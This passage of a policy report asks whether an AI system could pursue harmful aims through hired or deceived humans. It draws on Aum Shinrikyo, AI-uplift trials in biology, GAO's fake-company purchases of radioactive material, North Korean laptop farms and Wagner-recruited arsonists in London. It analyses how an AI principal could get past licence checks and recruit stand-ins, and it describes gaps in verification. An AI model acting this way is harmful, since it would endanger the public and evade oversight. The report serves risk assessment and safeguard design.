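One reason was a lack of tacit knowledge. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but had little practical experience with bacteria. Danzig said at the study's launch that growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The group's record fits this view. Endo and Tsuchiya had the same leader, wealth and need for secrecy, but Tsuchiya was working in his own field,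 chemistry, and produced a weapon that killed people. The comparison doesn't show whether the men's training or the difficulty of their tasks explains the difference, and Danzig's remark implies that both mattered.

Bad management did as much damage. Asahara changed direction on a whim, and his followers also looked into plasma guns, giant space mirrors and earthquake machines. The group released one biological product even though its own tests suggested that the product was harmless. Wittes (2011), in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, relays a column by David Ignatius, who read the CNAS study as showing that secrecy and hierarchy limited what such a group could do. The hierarchy let Asahara move money and people to a project immediately, but it also discouraged anyone from telling him that the project had failed.

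Danzig and colleagues found that the group had repeated accidents in both programmes but carried on. Its fear of the police led to hasty decisions. In 1990 it dismantled its weapons facilities because it mistook unrelated arrests for the start of a raid. In 1995, according to the Senate staff, its recruits in the armed forces warned of a real raid, and the group responded by attacking the subway.

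The chemical attacks killed far fewer people than Asahara hoped. In June 1994, members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in an attempt to kill judges. The judges survived, but the attack killed eight people and injured hundreds, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. The article reports 13 deaths and more than 5,000 hospital admissions from the Tokyo attack, though it says serious injuries were limited. Later counts put the deaths at 14. The group had also murdered people by simpler means. In 1989, it killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son.

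*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) stressed that the group failed to build a mass-casualty biological weapon despite its money, staff and motivation. The CNAS study put more weight on the group's persistence. It described Aum's trial and error as slow and risky, but concluded that "Aum found paths to WMD" and that other terrorists were likely to do so too. These conclusions are compatible because Rosenau was explaining the biological failure, while the CNAS study also covered the group's production of sarin.

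Conclusions drawn from Aum Shinrikyo rest on a single, very odd organisation. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) describes how the group became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services and policymakers around the world. Aum came to light because it had attacked a subway, so it may not resemble groups that gave up quietly, or any that avoided attention.

### Warnings that led nowhere

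In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around one of the group's buildings in a residential area. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack almost two years later.

The police had other opportunities. In 1990 they arrested three of the group's leaders for fraud in a land purchase, unaware that a chemical weapons facility was under construction there. After the Matsumoto attack they failed to connect the sarin to the group. In November 1994 they arrested followers over the break-in at NEC and found plans of sites belonging to six electronics firms and the names of dozens of members who worked for major electronics and chemical companies.

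Part of the explanation is legal. Ignatius noted that Japan had no law against making poison gas, so a detective who worked out what the group was making would have had no obvious charge to bring. Japanese law also gave religious organisations strong protection, which the group exploited so aggressively that one town reportedly paid it $9.2 million to leave. Ignatius thought the police were lax. The group had also recruited a few police officers, though the Senate staff did not say that these officers had blocked an investigation.

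Each sign was also easy to explain away, because a bad smell is usually just a nuisance and land fraud is usually about money. Timothy B. Lee's argument that a large project attracts attention was right about this group, which ran factories and annoyed its neighbours for years. But attention only protects people if someone with authority follows it up. No supplier is known to have stopped the weapons programmes. An attack finally exposed them, and the police then raided the group's sites across Japan.

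### What hired strangers could not supply

An AI principal today would be worse off than Asahara in several ways. His scientists lived on his premises and worked for years on dangerous tasks despite repeated failures, whereas a stranger hired by email could leave after the first accident. Asahara could also put an unwitting member to work beside someone who knew the purpose and could correct mistakes, much as Khan's network put Urs Tinner in the Malaysian factory.

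Secrecy would be a particular problem in difficult laboratory work, where people have to notice when a result looks wrong. A worker who does not know what the result is for may not notice. If the principal explains the purpose, it gains a better worker but risks a leak, as Khan did. Splitting the work among several contractors hides the purpose better, but nobody on site can tell why the pieces do not fit together. The parts made in Malaysia were easier to outsource because a machinist can check a metal part against a drawing without knowing what it is for.

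On this reading, the group's failure is reassuring. Aum could buy buildings and equipment, but its money could not make a virologist good at growing bacteria, and an AI system with a lot of money would have the same difficulty.

### Whether advice would have helped

The opposite reading is that the group lacked a competent adviser, which AI can now provide. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses Aum Shinrikyo as its example and argues that similar groups could "achieve far more devastating results" with AI assistance. The case history gives this some support, as Bleek attributes the failures as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the work and warns that later groups may be less inept.

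Advice might have helped Endo, a trained scientist working just outside his field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, suggests that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that AI systems can already supply some kinds of tacit knowledge and help with problems in real time through video and audio.

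Advice would not have solved all of the group's problems. The group ignored its own test results, and a leader who does that might ignore a chatbot too. An AI principal would be in Asahara's position rather than an adviser's, so it would read the bad results itself, with no frightened subordinates to hide them. It could still misjudge what to do next.

### Beginners in a real laboratory

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI advice helps people without laboratory training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial to date. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the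 internet alone. The participants received safety training but no instructions on how to do the work, and each worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus.

Rather like Aum Shinrikyo, these novices had good facilities and too little skill. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

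Even so, the AI group in the trial did better on four of the five tasks. The most telling task was growing cells in culture, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and did so about six days sooner. Across the four main tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI help could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

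So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The cell culture result is also evidence that tacit knowledge doesn't hinder every task equally. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard for people without a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it.

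The models had looked much stronger on written and computer-based tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices working only on computers were about four times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did even better without the novices, who were not getting the best out of them.

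In these studies, the novice was in charge and had to know what to ask. An AI system that directed the work would not depend on the novice's questions, but it would still depend on the novice to do the physical work and report accurately what he saw.

### Missing skill or bad advice?

If the novices failed because they lacked manual skill, better models might not help them much, but if the models misled them, the barrier will weaken as models improve. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, examined transcripts of the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This is good evidence that missing skill was not the only problem, but the analysis compared advice, not laboratory results, so it doesn't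 show how many of the novices would now succeed.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak go further. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills, and that governments should not count on inexperience to keep people safe. Their argument fits the cell culture result better than it fits the low rate of overall completion. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The 2025 trial found nothing near a fivefold benefit, but nobody has published a repeat of it with 2026 models.

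Even a well-informed adviser has to decide what to try after a failure, and Aum Shinrikyo spent years at that stage. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this skill in AI agents with 20 decisions from real laboratory records. The agents saw what the scientists had known at the time and had to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. One-sentence hints helped, which suggests that the models had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it. That problem may be solved faster than a lack of knowledge would be.

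Automation could also reduce the human skill a project needs. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. The person making the request does not need to know how to do the work, but people built the laboratory, prepared its materials, restocked it and fixed some of its breakdowns. Turner adds that the demonstrations did not involve living cells and did not show that novices could do dangerous work. A principal that used such a laboratory could use its staff's skill without recruiting them individually, but it would first have to get its request past whoever controls access.

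## US investigators who posed as companies to buy radioactive material

In three tests, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, posed as companies that wanted radioactive material. GAO reported both refusals and successes, which provides a small record of how often suppliers turn away a hidden buyer. Nobody kept a record of refusals in the cases of Khan and Aum Shinrikyo. In each test, GAO was the principal, and the officials and sellers were unwitting intermediaries.

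Hospitals use radioactive material to treat cancer, and industry uses it to find flaws in metal welds. Someone could also use it in a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who hold such material, but it has handed much of this work to "agreement states", which numbered 34 in 2007 and 40 by 2026. Regulators sort quantities of the material into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. GAO concentrated on category 3, which runs from the smallest amount that can cause permanent injury up to ten times that amount, where category 2 begins.

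### A licence for a company with no office

In 2003, GAO warned that weak licensing could let terrorists obtain radioactive material. The NRC gave its examiners new guidance in December 2006, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked GAO to find out whether the guidance was enough. *Nuclear Security* (2007), by GAO officials Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, reports the result.

The investigators registered two companies that existed only on paper. They sent nearly identical applications to the NRC and to an agreement state. An NRC examiner called nine days later and asked for corrections, including a promise that the company would return its machines to its office between construction jobs. The company had no office, but the investigators made the promise and the NRC accepted it. The licence arrived about four weeks after they applied.

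The NRC's guidance suggested 12 checks, including a web search for the company. Examiners could skip the checks if they saw no reason for suspicion. Kutz and colleagues thought a web search or a few calls to local government offices would have raised serious doubts.

The investigators then altered the licence so that the company appeared free to buy more than the NRC had allowed. Two suppliers quoted prices and agreed to ship, and one offered twice as many machines as the company had asked for, with a discount. Together the orders would have reached category 3. A representative of one supplier told the investigators that his company did not check customers' licences with the NRC. GAO bought nothing, so a supplier might still have backed out before shipping.

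The second application went to Maryland, according to PBS (2007). The state's examiner said by telephone that she would visit the company before granting a licence, and GAO withdrew because there was nothing to visit. This is the closest the three tests come to a controlled comparison, because two regulators received almost the same application and only one required a visit. One application to each regulator is very little evidence, but Maryland visited every new applicant as a matter of policy, so the result did not depend on an unusually alert examiner.

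### Three empty buildings

After the first test, the NRC briefly suspended its licensing programme, then announced that any new applicant for this kind of licence would receive a visit or have to appear in person. GAO's 2016 report *Nuclear Security*, which has the same main title as the earlier testimony, describes a second test, this time of the reformed process.

GAO set up three companies and rented premises for each, but left them empty. In 2015 it applied to an NRC regional office and two agreement states. Each company asked for permission to hold one radioactive source of a type used to survey oil and gas wells, in an amount just below the threshold for category 2.

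The NRC office and one of the states did not grant a licence. According to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, their inspectors found inadequate safety facilities and the applications were incomplete. The inspectors also asked about the business, and the investigators struggled to answer some questions because they had invented the company, as they admitted in a passage quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals.

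The reviewer from the other state also found an empty site. The investigators assured the reviewer that the company would build its facilities, hire staff and set up secure storage once it had the licence. The reviewer accepted this and handed over the licence at the end of the visit. The state later concluded that the reviewer had not followed all of its procedures.

All three regulators used essentially the same guidance, so a visit alone doesn't explain the different results. Two inspectors treated the empty building as a reason to withhold a licence, while the third accepted promises that nobody could check that day. In Maryland eight years earlier, the prospect of a visit had been enough to stop GAO because it had not rented anything. A principal who can afford rent can get past that obstacle, and public safety then depends on how carefully the inspector looks.

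GAO used the genuine licence to order a source from one seller and an altered copy to order another from a second seller. Both sellers were ready to deliver, and the two sources together would have amounted to a category 2 quantity. GAO stopped before paying, as it had in 2007.

Duncan White (2016), an NRC health physicist, stressed on the day of publication that GAO had obtained a licence in only one case out of three. That is a fair summary of the licensing visits, and the result is an improvement on the earlier examiner, who made no site visit. It is less informative about the sellers, since both of those GAO approached with the licence were willing to supply it. A one-in-three success rate is also weak protection against a principal who can make several attempts, although each refusal gives regulators a name they can warn one another about.

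### Two deliveries

For the third test, starting in 2020, GAO set up five shell companies in four agreement states, with websites but no premises, and used counterfeit licences instead of applying for real ones, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. GAO published the results in *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), which the chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security had requested.

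Two American vendors accepted a forged licence, took payment and shipped category 3 quantities of radioactive material. An investigator posing as the buyer's representative inspected each shipment, refused it and had it returned, so the material never left the control of the vendor or the shipper. Earlier tests had ended with a promise to supply, so they had not shown that a seller would complete the sale.

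In a third attempt, which failed, GAO approached vendors in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America so that it could also test American customs checks. One vendor was about to sell when it contacted the state named on the licence. State officials saw that the licence was fraudulent and alerted the FBI, which traced the order to GAO. US regulations did not require the vendor to make this check, and GAO observed that doing so was against the vendor's financial interest.

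GAO eventually abandoned the customs test. Some foreign vendors referred the investigators to American subsidiaries, some did not sell such small quantities, and others would not use the shipping company that GAO had vetted. None of these responses counts as a refusal based on suspicion.

The two completed purchases do not show what share of American sellers GAO could have deceived. The investigators asked about availability, price and shipping before they chose "viable vendors", and the public report does not give the number of sellers they contacted. A seller who disliked the first enquiry and never replied would be missing from the results. GAO also left out one finding and some details of its methods because the NRC considered them sensitive. Even with these gaps, the test is better evidence about suppliers than the Khan case, which was discovered through a seizure.

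### Asking the office that issued the licence

A seller of category 1 or 2 material must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator or through the NRC's online verification system. A seller of category 3 material must also verify the buyer's licence, but can do so by getting a copy from the buyer.

Even a careful reading of a licence copy may not reveal a forgery, and the buyer who supplies the copy has the most reason to falsify it. Contacting the issuing authority adds a check that is independent of the buyer. The foreign vendor did not have to recognise or even suspect a forgery, because the state could compare the licence with its own records. In the Khan case, SCOPE and the Malaysian authorities could not have made this check, because Malaysia did not control the centrifuge parts and there was no licence to ask about.

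Such a call would have shown the two American vendors in 2022 that their customer had no licence. It would have been less useful in the earlier tests. The regulator could have noticed that someone had changed the terms of the companies' licences, but it would also have confirmed that the companies were genuine licence holders, because it had approved them. For the one order that GAO placed with an unaltered licence, the call would have falsely reassured the seller. A regulator can only confirm what it knows, so the value of the call depends on how well the regulator inspected the company beforehand.

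None of the tests measured how well compulsory verification works. GAO did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities in 2022, because sellers would have had to verify the licence. The evidence for the safeguard therefore comes from the one foreign vendor who used it voluntarily and from the fact that a regulator has no record of a licence it never issued.

In 2022, 30 of the 39 agreement states did not enter their category 3 licences in the NRC's licensing database, so a seller who looked up a customer online would often have found nothing and had to telephone the state. In 2016 GAO had recommended adding these licences to the database and adding category 3 material to the national system that tracks category 1 and 2 material from one holder to the next. Tracking helps regulators see what a customer already has, which they cannot learn from a licence check because it shows only what the customer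 may hold. The NRC's staff had proposed such tracking in 2009, but the commissioners split two to two and did not adopt it.

### How much harm the material could do

The NRC has always considered the danger smaller than GAO does. In a statement on the first test, the NRC (2007) said that a dirty bomb made from the machines in question would have "the radiation equivalent of a CAT scan to the chest and stomach". It called the risk small but promised to keep terrorists from using the material.

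The two agencies seem to agree on most of the physics but count different harms. Physics Today's *Government sting acquires dirty bomb materials* (2022) reported GAO's view that a bomb with a category 3 quantity would kill few people, if any, by radiation. But GAO expects hundreds of deaths during panicked evacuations and billions of dollars in costs from relocating people and cleaning up the contaminated area. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington, where a release of less than a category 3 quantity cost $156 million. The NRC counts only prompt deaths and the immediate health effects of radiation when it decides what security to require, and by that measure category 3 material is a minor problem.

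The NRC also complained that GAO had looked at the consequences of an attack without considering how likely one was or what real adversaries could do. The objection is reasonable, because a successful purchase by government investigators does not show that anyone else is trying. A task force of 14 federal agencies and one state organisation found no significant gaps in the protection of radioactive sources that the agencies were not already addressing.

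GAO cited federal nuclear security officials who saw growing interest in dirty bombs. It also described the 2019 arrest of a technician who had stolen three radiography devices from his workplace in Arizona and, according to a court filing, meant to release the material at a shopping mall. The case is evidence that someone might want to use such material, but it has little bearing on licence checks because the technician stole from his employer rather than deceiving a seller.

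### A tied vote

In 2022 the NRC agreed that sellers should have to check category 3 licences with the regulator. It could have ordered this at once but said it lacked a sufficient basis to do so. Its spokesman, David McIntyre, told Physics Today that immediate requirements could disrupt important medical, academic and industrial uses. The NRC's chair explained in a letter (NRC, 2023) that the agency had instead reminded sellers that they were free to contact the regulator. Its staff also drafted a rule that would make the check compulsory.

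The draft failed in March 2024. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) lists Chair Christopher Hanson and Commissioner Crowell in favour, while Commissioners Wright and Caputo rejected the verification requirement. A Federal Register notice (2024) ended the rulemaking the following month.

Caputo set out her reasons in *Comments of Commissioner Caputo on SECY-22-0112* (2024). The rule would have affected more than 4,000 licence holders at a net cost of $23.1 million, and the staff had not quantified any gain in safety or security. She cited a 2017 staff assessment that the threat had not changed significantly since 1975. She also regarded GAO's findings as isolated lapses in carrying out sound requirements.

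That last argument fits the second test, in which a state reviewer ignored procedure, but it fits the third poorly, because the requirements allowed a seller to rely on a copy of the licence and GAO did not report that the two vendors had broken any rule.

Whether the rule was worth its cost depends on which benefits one counts. If it had a one-in-six chance of preventing a clean-up as expensive as the one at the University of Washington, the expected saving would have exceeded its cost. But the NRC bases its security policy on health effects, so it gives little weight to savings on clean-up. Nobody has published a good estimate of how likely the rule was to prevent such a clean-up.

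### What had changed by the end of 2026

The lasting reform followed the first test. The NRC told GAO in 2025 that regulators visit every unknown applicant for a licence and work through a checklist. Since the second test, the NRC has trained examiners to be more thorough and told them to stop presuming that applicants are acting in good faith.

The checks that sellers make have barely changed. The NRC planned to add features such as QR codes that would make false licences easier to detect, and to finish testing them by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. It then postponed this work to upgrade its verification system, and now expects to finish in early 2027. In March 2026 GAO still listed both of its 2022 recommendations as open. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June letter to the NRC's chairman, says Congress could consider directing the agency to update its category 3 security.

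Other parts of the system may become looser. In April, the NRC issued a proposal, *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026), under an executive order to revise its regulations. It would end the requirements to confirm every week that category 2 material is still in place and to reinvestigate every ten years anyone with unescorted access to category 1 or 2 material. The NRC argues that holders use many of these sources daily and would notice a loss, and that no reinvestigation has led a holder to withdraw anyone's access. The final version was due on 31 March 2027, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank.

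A separate May proposal from the NRC (2026) would let some users of portable gauges and other equipment register with the regulator instead of applying for an individual licence. *Material Changes* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that these users would have to stay below set quantities and would still face inspections. GAO's fictitious company of 2007 posed as roughly this kind of customer, since it sought construction machines. Neither proposal includes compulsory verification of category 3 licences among its main changes.

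### An AI system in the investigators' place

GAO's investigators did much of their work by correspondence. In the first test, they hardly needed to leave their office in Washington, and in the third they worked without premises and used only publicly available information and technology. An AI agent that can write emails and make payments could in principle do this kind of work, and a seller who relies on a copy of a licence has no particular reason to ask whether a person sent it.

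But trained investigators planned these tests and could draw on years of GAO reports about the licensing system. People also carried out several of the steps, including taking a course in radiation safety, meeting the inspectors at the rented buildings, and being present when the shipments arrived. The tests therefore do not show that software could have managed any of the three operations alone.

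The meetings with inspectors would probably be the hardest part for an AI system acting through a hired stand-in. Two of GAO's applications failed at this stage, even though the investigators answering questions had invented the company themselves. A stand-in who believed the company was real would know less about it and might do worse. If the AI system prepared him to give false answers, he would have good reason to suspect fraud, and the system would be relying on a knowing or wilfully blind accomplice. He would also face a legal risk that GAO's investigators, who were working for Congress, did not.

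The sellers' part in the tests is more troubling, because every seller that agreed to supply GAO did so without knowing who the buyer was. This is further evidence against the claim that AI needs willing humans. The foreign vendor's call to the state is evidence for the safeguard claim, and it would have worked just as well against an AI system, because the state would have had no record of the licence whoever sent it.

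## People recruited online by states they could not see

GAO's investigators could apply for a licence from their office, but someone had to meet an inspector or look over a shipment in person. A principal that can never appear in person has to send somebody else. In recent years, North Korea and Russia have done this by recruiting people their agents had met only online. North Korea paid US residents to look after computers, and Russia paid people in Europe to carry out sabotage. In some of these cases, courts have established much of what the recruits knew and how well they did the work.

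### The laptops in Christina Chapman's house

Thousands of IT workers controlled by the North Korean state take remote jobs at Western companies under other people's names. The government receives an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of the revenue, according to a public warning from the FBI, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (October 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) gives an estimate of $800 million a year for the whole practice.

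The workers can write software from anywhere, and many live in North Korea, China or Russia. But an American employer usually mails a new remote worker a laptop and expects the worker to use it in the United States, so somebody there has to receive it and look after it. Investigators call a home that holds several of these laptops a "laptop farm".

Christina Chapman ran one of the largest of these operations from her house in Litchfield Park, Arizona. In 2020 a stranger approached her on LinkedIn and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company, according to Michigan Public's *Arizona woman to serve 8 years for identity theft scheme* (2025). Over the next three years she took in employers' laptops, posted 49 devices abroad and passed the workers' wages through her own bank accounts. The US tax authority, the IRS, helped investigate the case. According to its *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M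 information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the workers used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies and two international ones, including a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer and a leading television network. The scheme brought in more than $17 million.

The employers were unwitting intermediaries for the North Korean government. They supplied the equipment and the salaries because they thought they had hired Americans working from home.

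It is less clear what Chapman knew. She told the FBI she had no idea that North Korea was involved (Gerut, 2025, *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million*). Her lawyers said that she did not understand at first how serious or illegal the work was, and that once she did, she continued because she needed money for her dying mother's cancer treatment. She pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy, aggravated identity theft and money laundering conspiracy. None of these offences depends on which country the workers came from, so her plea does not settle whether she knew North Korea was involved.

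It is much harder to believe that she did not know about the fraud. She forged payroll cheques in other people's names and labelled each laptop with the company that owned it and the identity used with it. When she learned that the FBI was raiding her house, she deleted about ten online conversations with the workers. She had also posted 35 packages to a Chinese city near the North Korean border, a possible clue to who was behind the scheme. On this evidence, she knowingly took part in the fraud but was either deceived or wilfully blind about who was behind it.

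Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI assistant director, said after the sentencing that North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens" like Chapman. His statement closely resembles the claim that AI needs willing humans. But Chapman was willing to break the law for money, and nobody has shown that she was willing to fund a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea did not need that second kind of willingness, which is rare.

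Chapman charged the workers $176,850 for her services, about 1 per cent of what the scheme brought in. Federal agents searched her home in October 2023, about three years into the arrangement, and seized more than 90 laptops. The official account of the case does not include the reason for the search. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison and ordered her to pay back the $176,850.

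The workers also applied to two US government agencies and generally failed. Stricter vetting is a plausible reason, though the official account gives none.

### Helpers who stayed for years

American courts have since sentenced several people for similar work. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, from May 2026, covers the seventh and eighth laptop farmers sentenced in five months. Matthew Knoot of Nashville earned $15,100 for about a year's work. Erick Prince of New York earned $89,000 over four years and also used his own company to supply the workers to employers as "certified" staff. Each received 18 months in prison. Court documents say Prince knew that the workers were abroad and using false or stolen identities, which again shows knowledge of the fraud but not of the government behind it.

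Larger operators received longer terms. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced a 108-month sentence for Kejia Wang of New Jersey, whose scheme involved more than 100 companies and at least 80 stolen identities. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, received 60 months for stealing Americans' identities and selling them to the workers, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

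These helpers were very reliable, even though they had never met their employer. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) describes an indictment in which prosecutors allege that two more Americans worked for the scheme from 2019 to 2026, at about 70 companies. No court has tried that case, but Chapman and Prince also lasted for years. The job suited a distant principal because it took little skill, the pay kept coming, and the remote worker would soon notice if a machine went offline.

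Besides paying Americans, some of the workers have used threats of violence to keep them from backing out, according to the FBI. Greig adds that, according to the bureau, the workers have hired people in the United States to go to companies and laptop farmers' homes to intimidate them. A principal with no physical presence in the country could therefore still have people there intimidated in person.

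In June 2025, the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states, and in September 2026 agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas. They found 187 devices in the Texas homes, fewer than five per home on average, so each search removed much less of the operation than the raid on Chapman's house had.

In its October warning, the FBI described a growing reliance on "witting and unwitting Americans" but did not estimate how many were in each group. It said the workers deliberately look for people under financial stress, and some prefer people likely to do what they are asked "without question if paid". A principal that recruits this way is looking for people who will choose not to find out what they are involved in.

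The North Korean workers have also begun hiring freelancers in Pakistan, India, Nigeria and nearby countries to complete their assignments for a fraction of the salary. In these cases the employer believes it has hired an American, and the freelancer may well believe he has an ordinary client. The FBI acknowledges that victims may then find it hard to see North Korea's involvement.

As in the Khan case, the record leaves out anyone who ignored the first message or soon backed away. It shows that North Korea could find enough helpers, but not how many people it had to ask.

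### A warehouse fire in Leyton

Unlike receiving a laptop, setting fire to a building is obviously harmful. Late on 20 March 2024, a fire damaged two warehouse units on an industrial estate in Leyton, east London. The companies that used them sent parcels, humanitarian aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. Sixty firefighters attended and residents of nearby flats had to leave their homes, but nobody was hurt. The fire caused about £1.3 million in damage, according to the judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025).

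The judge found that the Wagner Group had commissioned the attack. Wagner began as a private military company, came under the direct control of the Russian leadership in 2023 and is a banned terrorist organisation in Britain. Its recruit in England was Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old from Leicestershire who worked for his father and dealt in cocaine. In June 2023 Earl joined a pro-Wagner channel on the messaging app Telegram. He was soon in touch with two accounts, Privet Bot and Lucky Strike, and accepted an offer of paid "missions" from them.

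Earl stayed at home on the night of the fire. He had passed the job to an online contact, Jake Reeves, who passed it to a friend, Nii Mensah. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and Asmena found a driver, whom the jury later acquitted. The five convicted men were between 19 and 22.

| | Part in the fire | What he knew that night | Money | Time in custody, including other offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
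| Earl | Commissioned it | That it was for Wagner and Russia | Said he received €5,000 | 17 years |
| Reeves | Recruited Mensah | That the target was a "bad person" | Said he was promised £8,000 | 12 years |
| Mensah | Recruited two others, filmed the fire | That it was arson | Said he was promised £20,000 | 9 years |
| Rose | Lit it | That it was arson | Promised money, never paid | 8 years 10 months |
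| Asmena | Found the driver, waited in the car | That it was arson | Promised money, never paid | 7 years |

The sums come mostly from what the men told psychiatrists and probation officers, and they are hard to reconcile, since Reeves apparently offered Mensah more than twice his own fee. There is better evidence of what the men knew. The prosecution accepted that only Earl understood the attack's purpose at the time. The Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation* likewise states that the men who carried out the attack did not know they were working for Wagner.

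The prosecution argued that the arson had a "terrorist connection", which increases a sentence. The defence replied that a man cannot share a purpose he has never heard of. The judge sided with the prosecution. She compared the arsonists to a burglar who agrees to steal a locked case without knowing that it holds medicine for a gravely ill patient. The burglar does not intend to harm the patient, but his crime is graver because he took the job without knowing what was at stake. She did treat the men's ignorance as a reason to increase their sentences only moderately. English law therefore makes a hired stranger bear part of the risk of his employer's purpose, which ought to discourage people from taking such jobs without asking questions, but only if they have heard of the rule.

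### What the men did once they knew

The handlers disliked how clumsily the men had done the job and apparently refused to pay the full fee. They told Earl that he would need their approval for the place and time of the next fire. They then directed him to a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair, whose owner, a Russian dissident, was also to be kidnapped.

By now Reeves knew who was behind the orders, but he stayed, boasted about it to a friend and approached Mensah again. The judge said Mensah was "quite prepared" to consider similar work for money once he knew the background. This suggests that ignorance was not the only thing keeping these men in the plot.

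Another of Earl's contacts, Ashton Evans, knew part of the warehouse's postcode three days before the fire. He discussed the Mayfair plan with Earl and asked whether there was a way to do it without hurting anyone, but he also named a price of £25,000. He never told the police, even after reading about Earl's arrest. He later claimed he had been stringing Earl along to get a refund on some poor-quality cocaine. A jury convicted him of failing to disclose information about terrorist acts. Evans knew enough to stop an attack, but he had his own reasons to avoid the police. An online recruiter's contacts in the drug trade will often have such reasons.

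The Mayfair plan failed because the police arrested Earl before it could be carried out. Local officers investigated the Leyton fire at first. Ten days after it, somebody set fire to a warehouse in Spain owned by the same Ukrainian company. When London police learned of this, counter-terrorism detectives took over, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed*. They arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the Leyton fire, and found his messages to the two Wagner accounts on his phone. Street cameras had filmed the Leyton attack, and Rose had dropped a knife with his DNA on it.

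The men would probably have been caught anyway, given the cameras and the knife. But the link to Russia emerged because the principal had attacked the same company twice and Earl had kept the evidence. The police arrested everyone in the British part of the chain but, as the judge observed, no Russian national had risked discovery or capture.

### How often the plots fail

The London case is one of 151 incidents in a dataset kept by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and GLOBSEC, a Slovak policy institute. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) covers the four years to February 2026 and identifies 172 perpetrators. About 95 per cent of them had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence. Russia denies running such a campaign.

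The dataset's first edition, from 2025, listed 110 incidents, 89 carried out and 21 foiled by the authorities. According to the German broadcaster DW, recruiters worked mainly online, particularly through Telegram, but also through friends and family. The Leyton fire fits this pattern, since Earl met his handlers on Telegram but the men who went to the warehouse were friends and neighbours.

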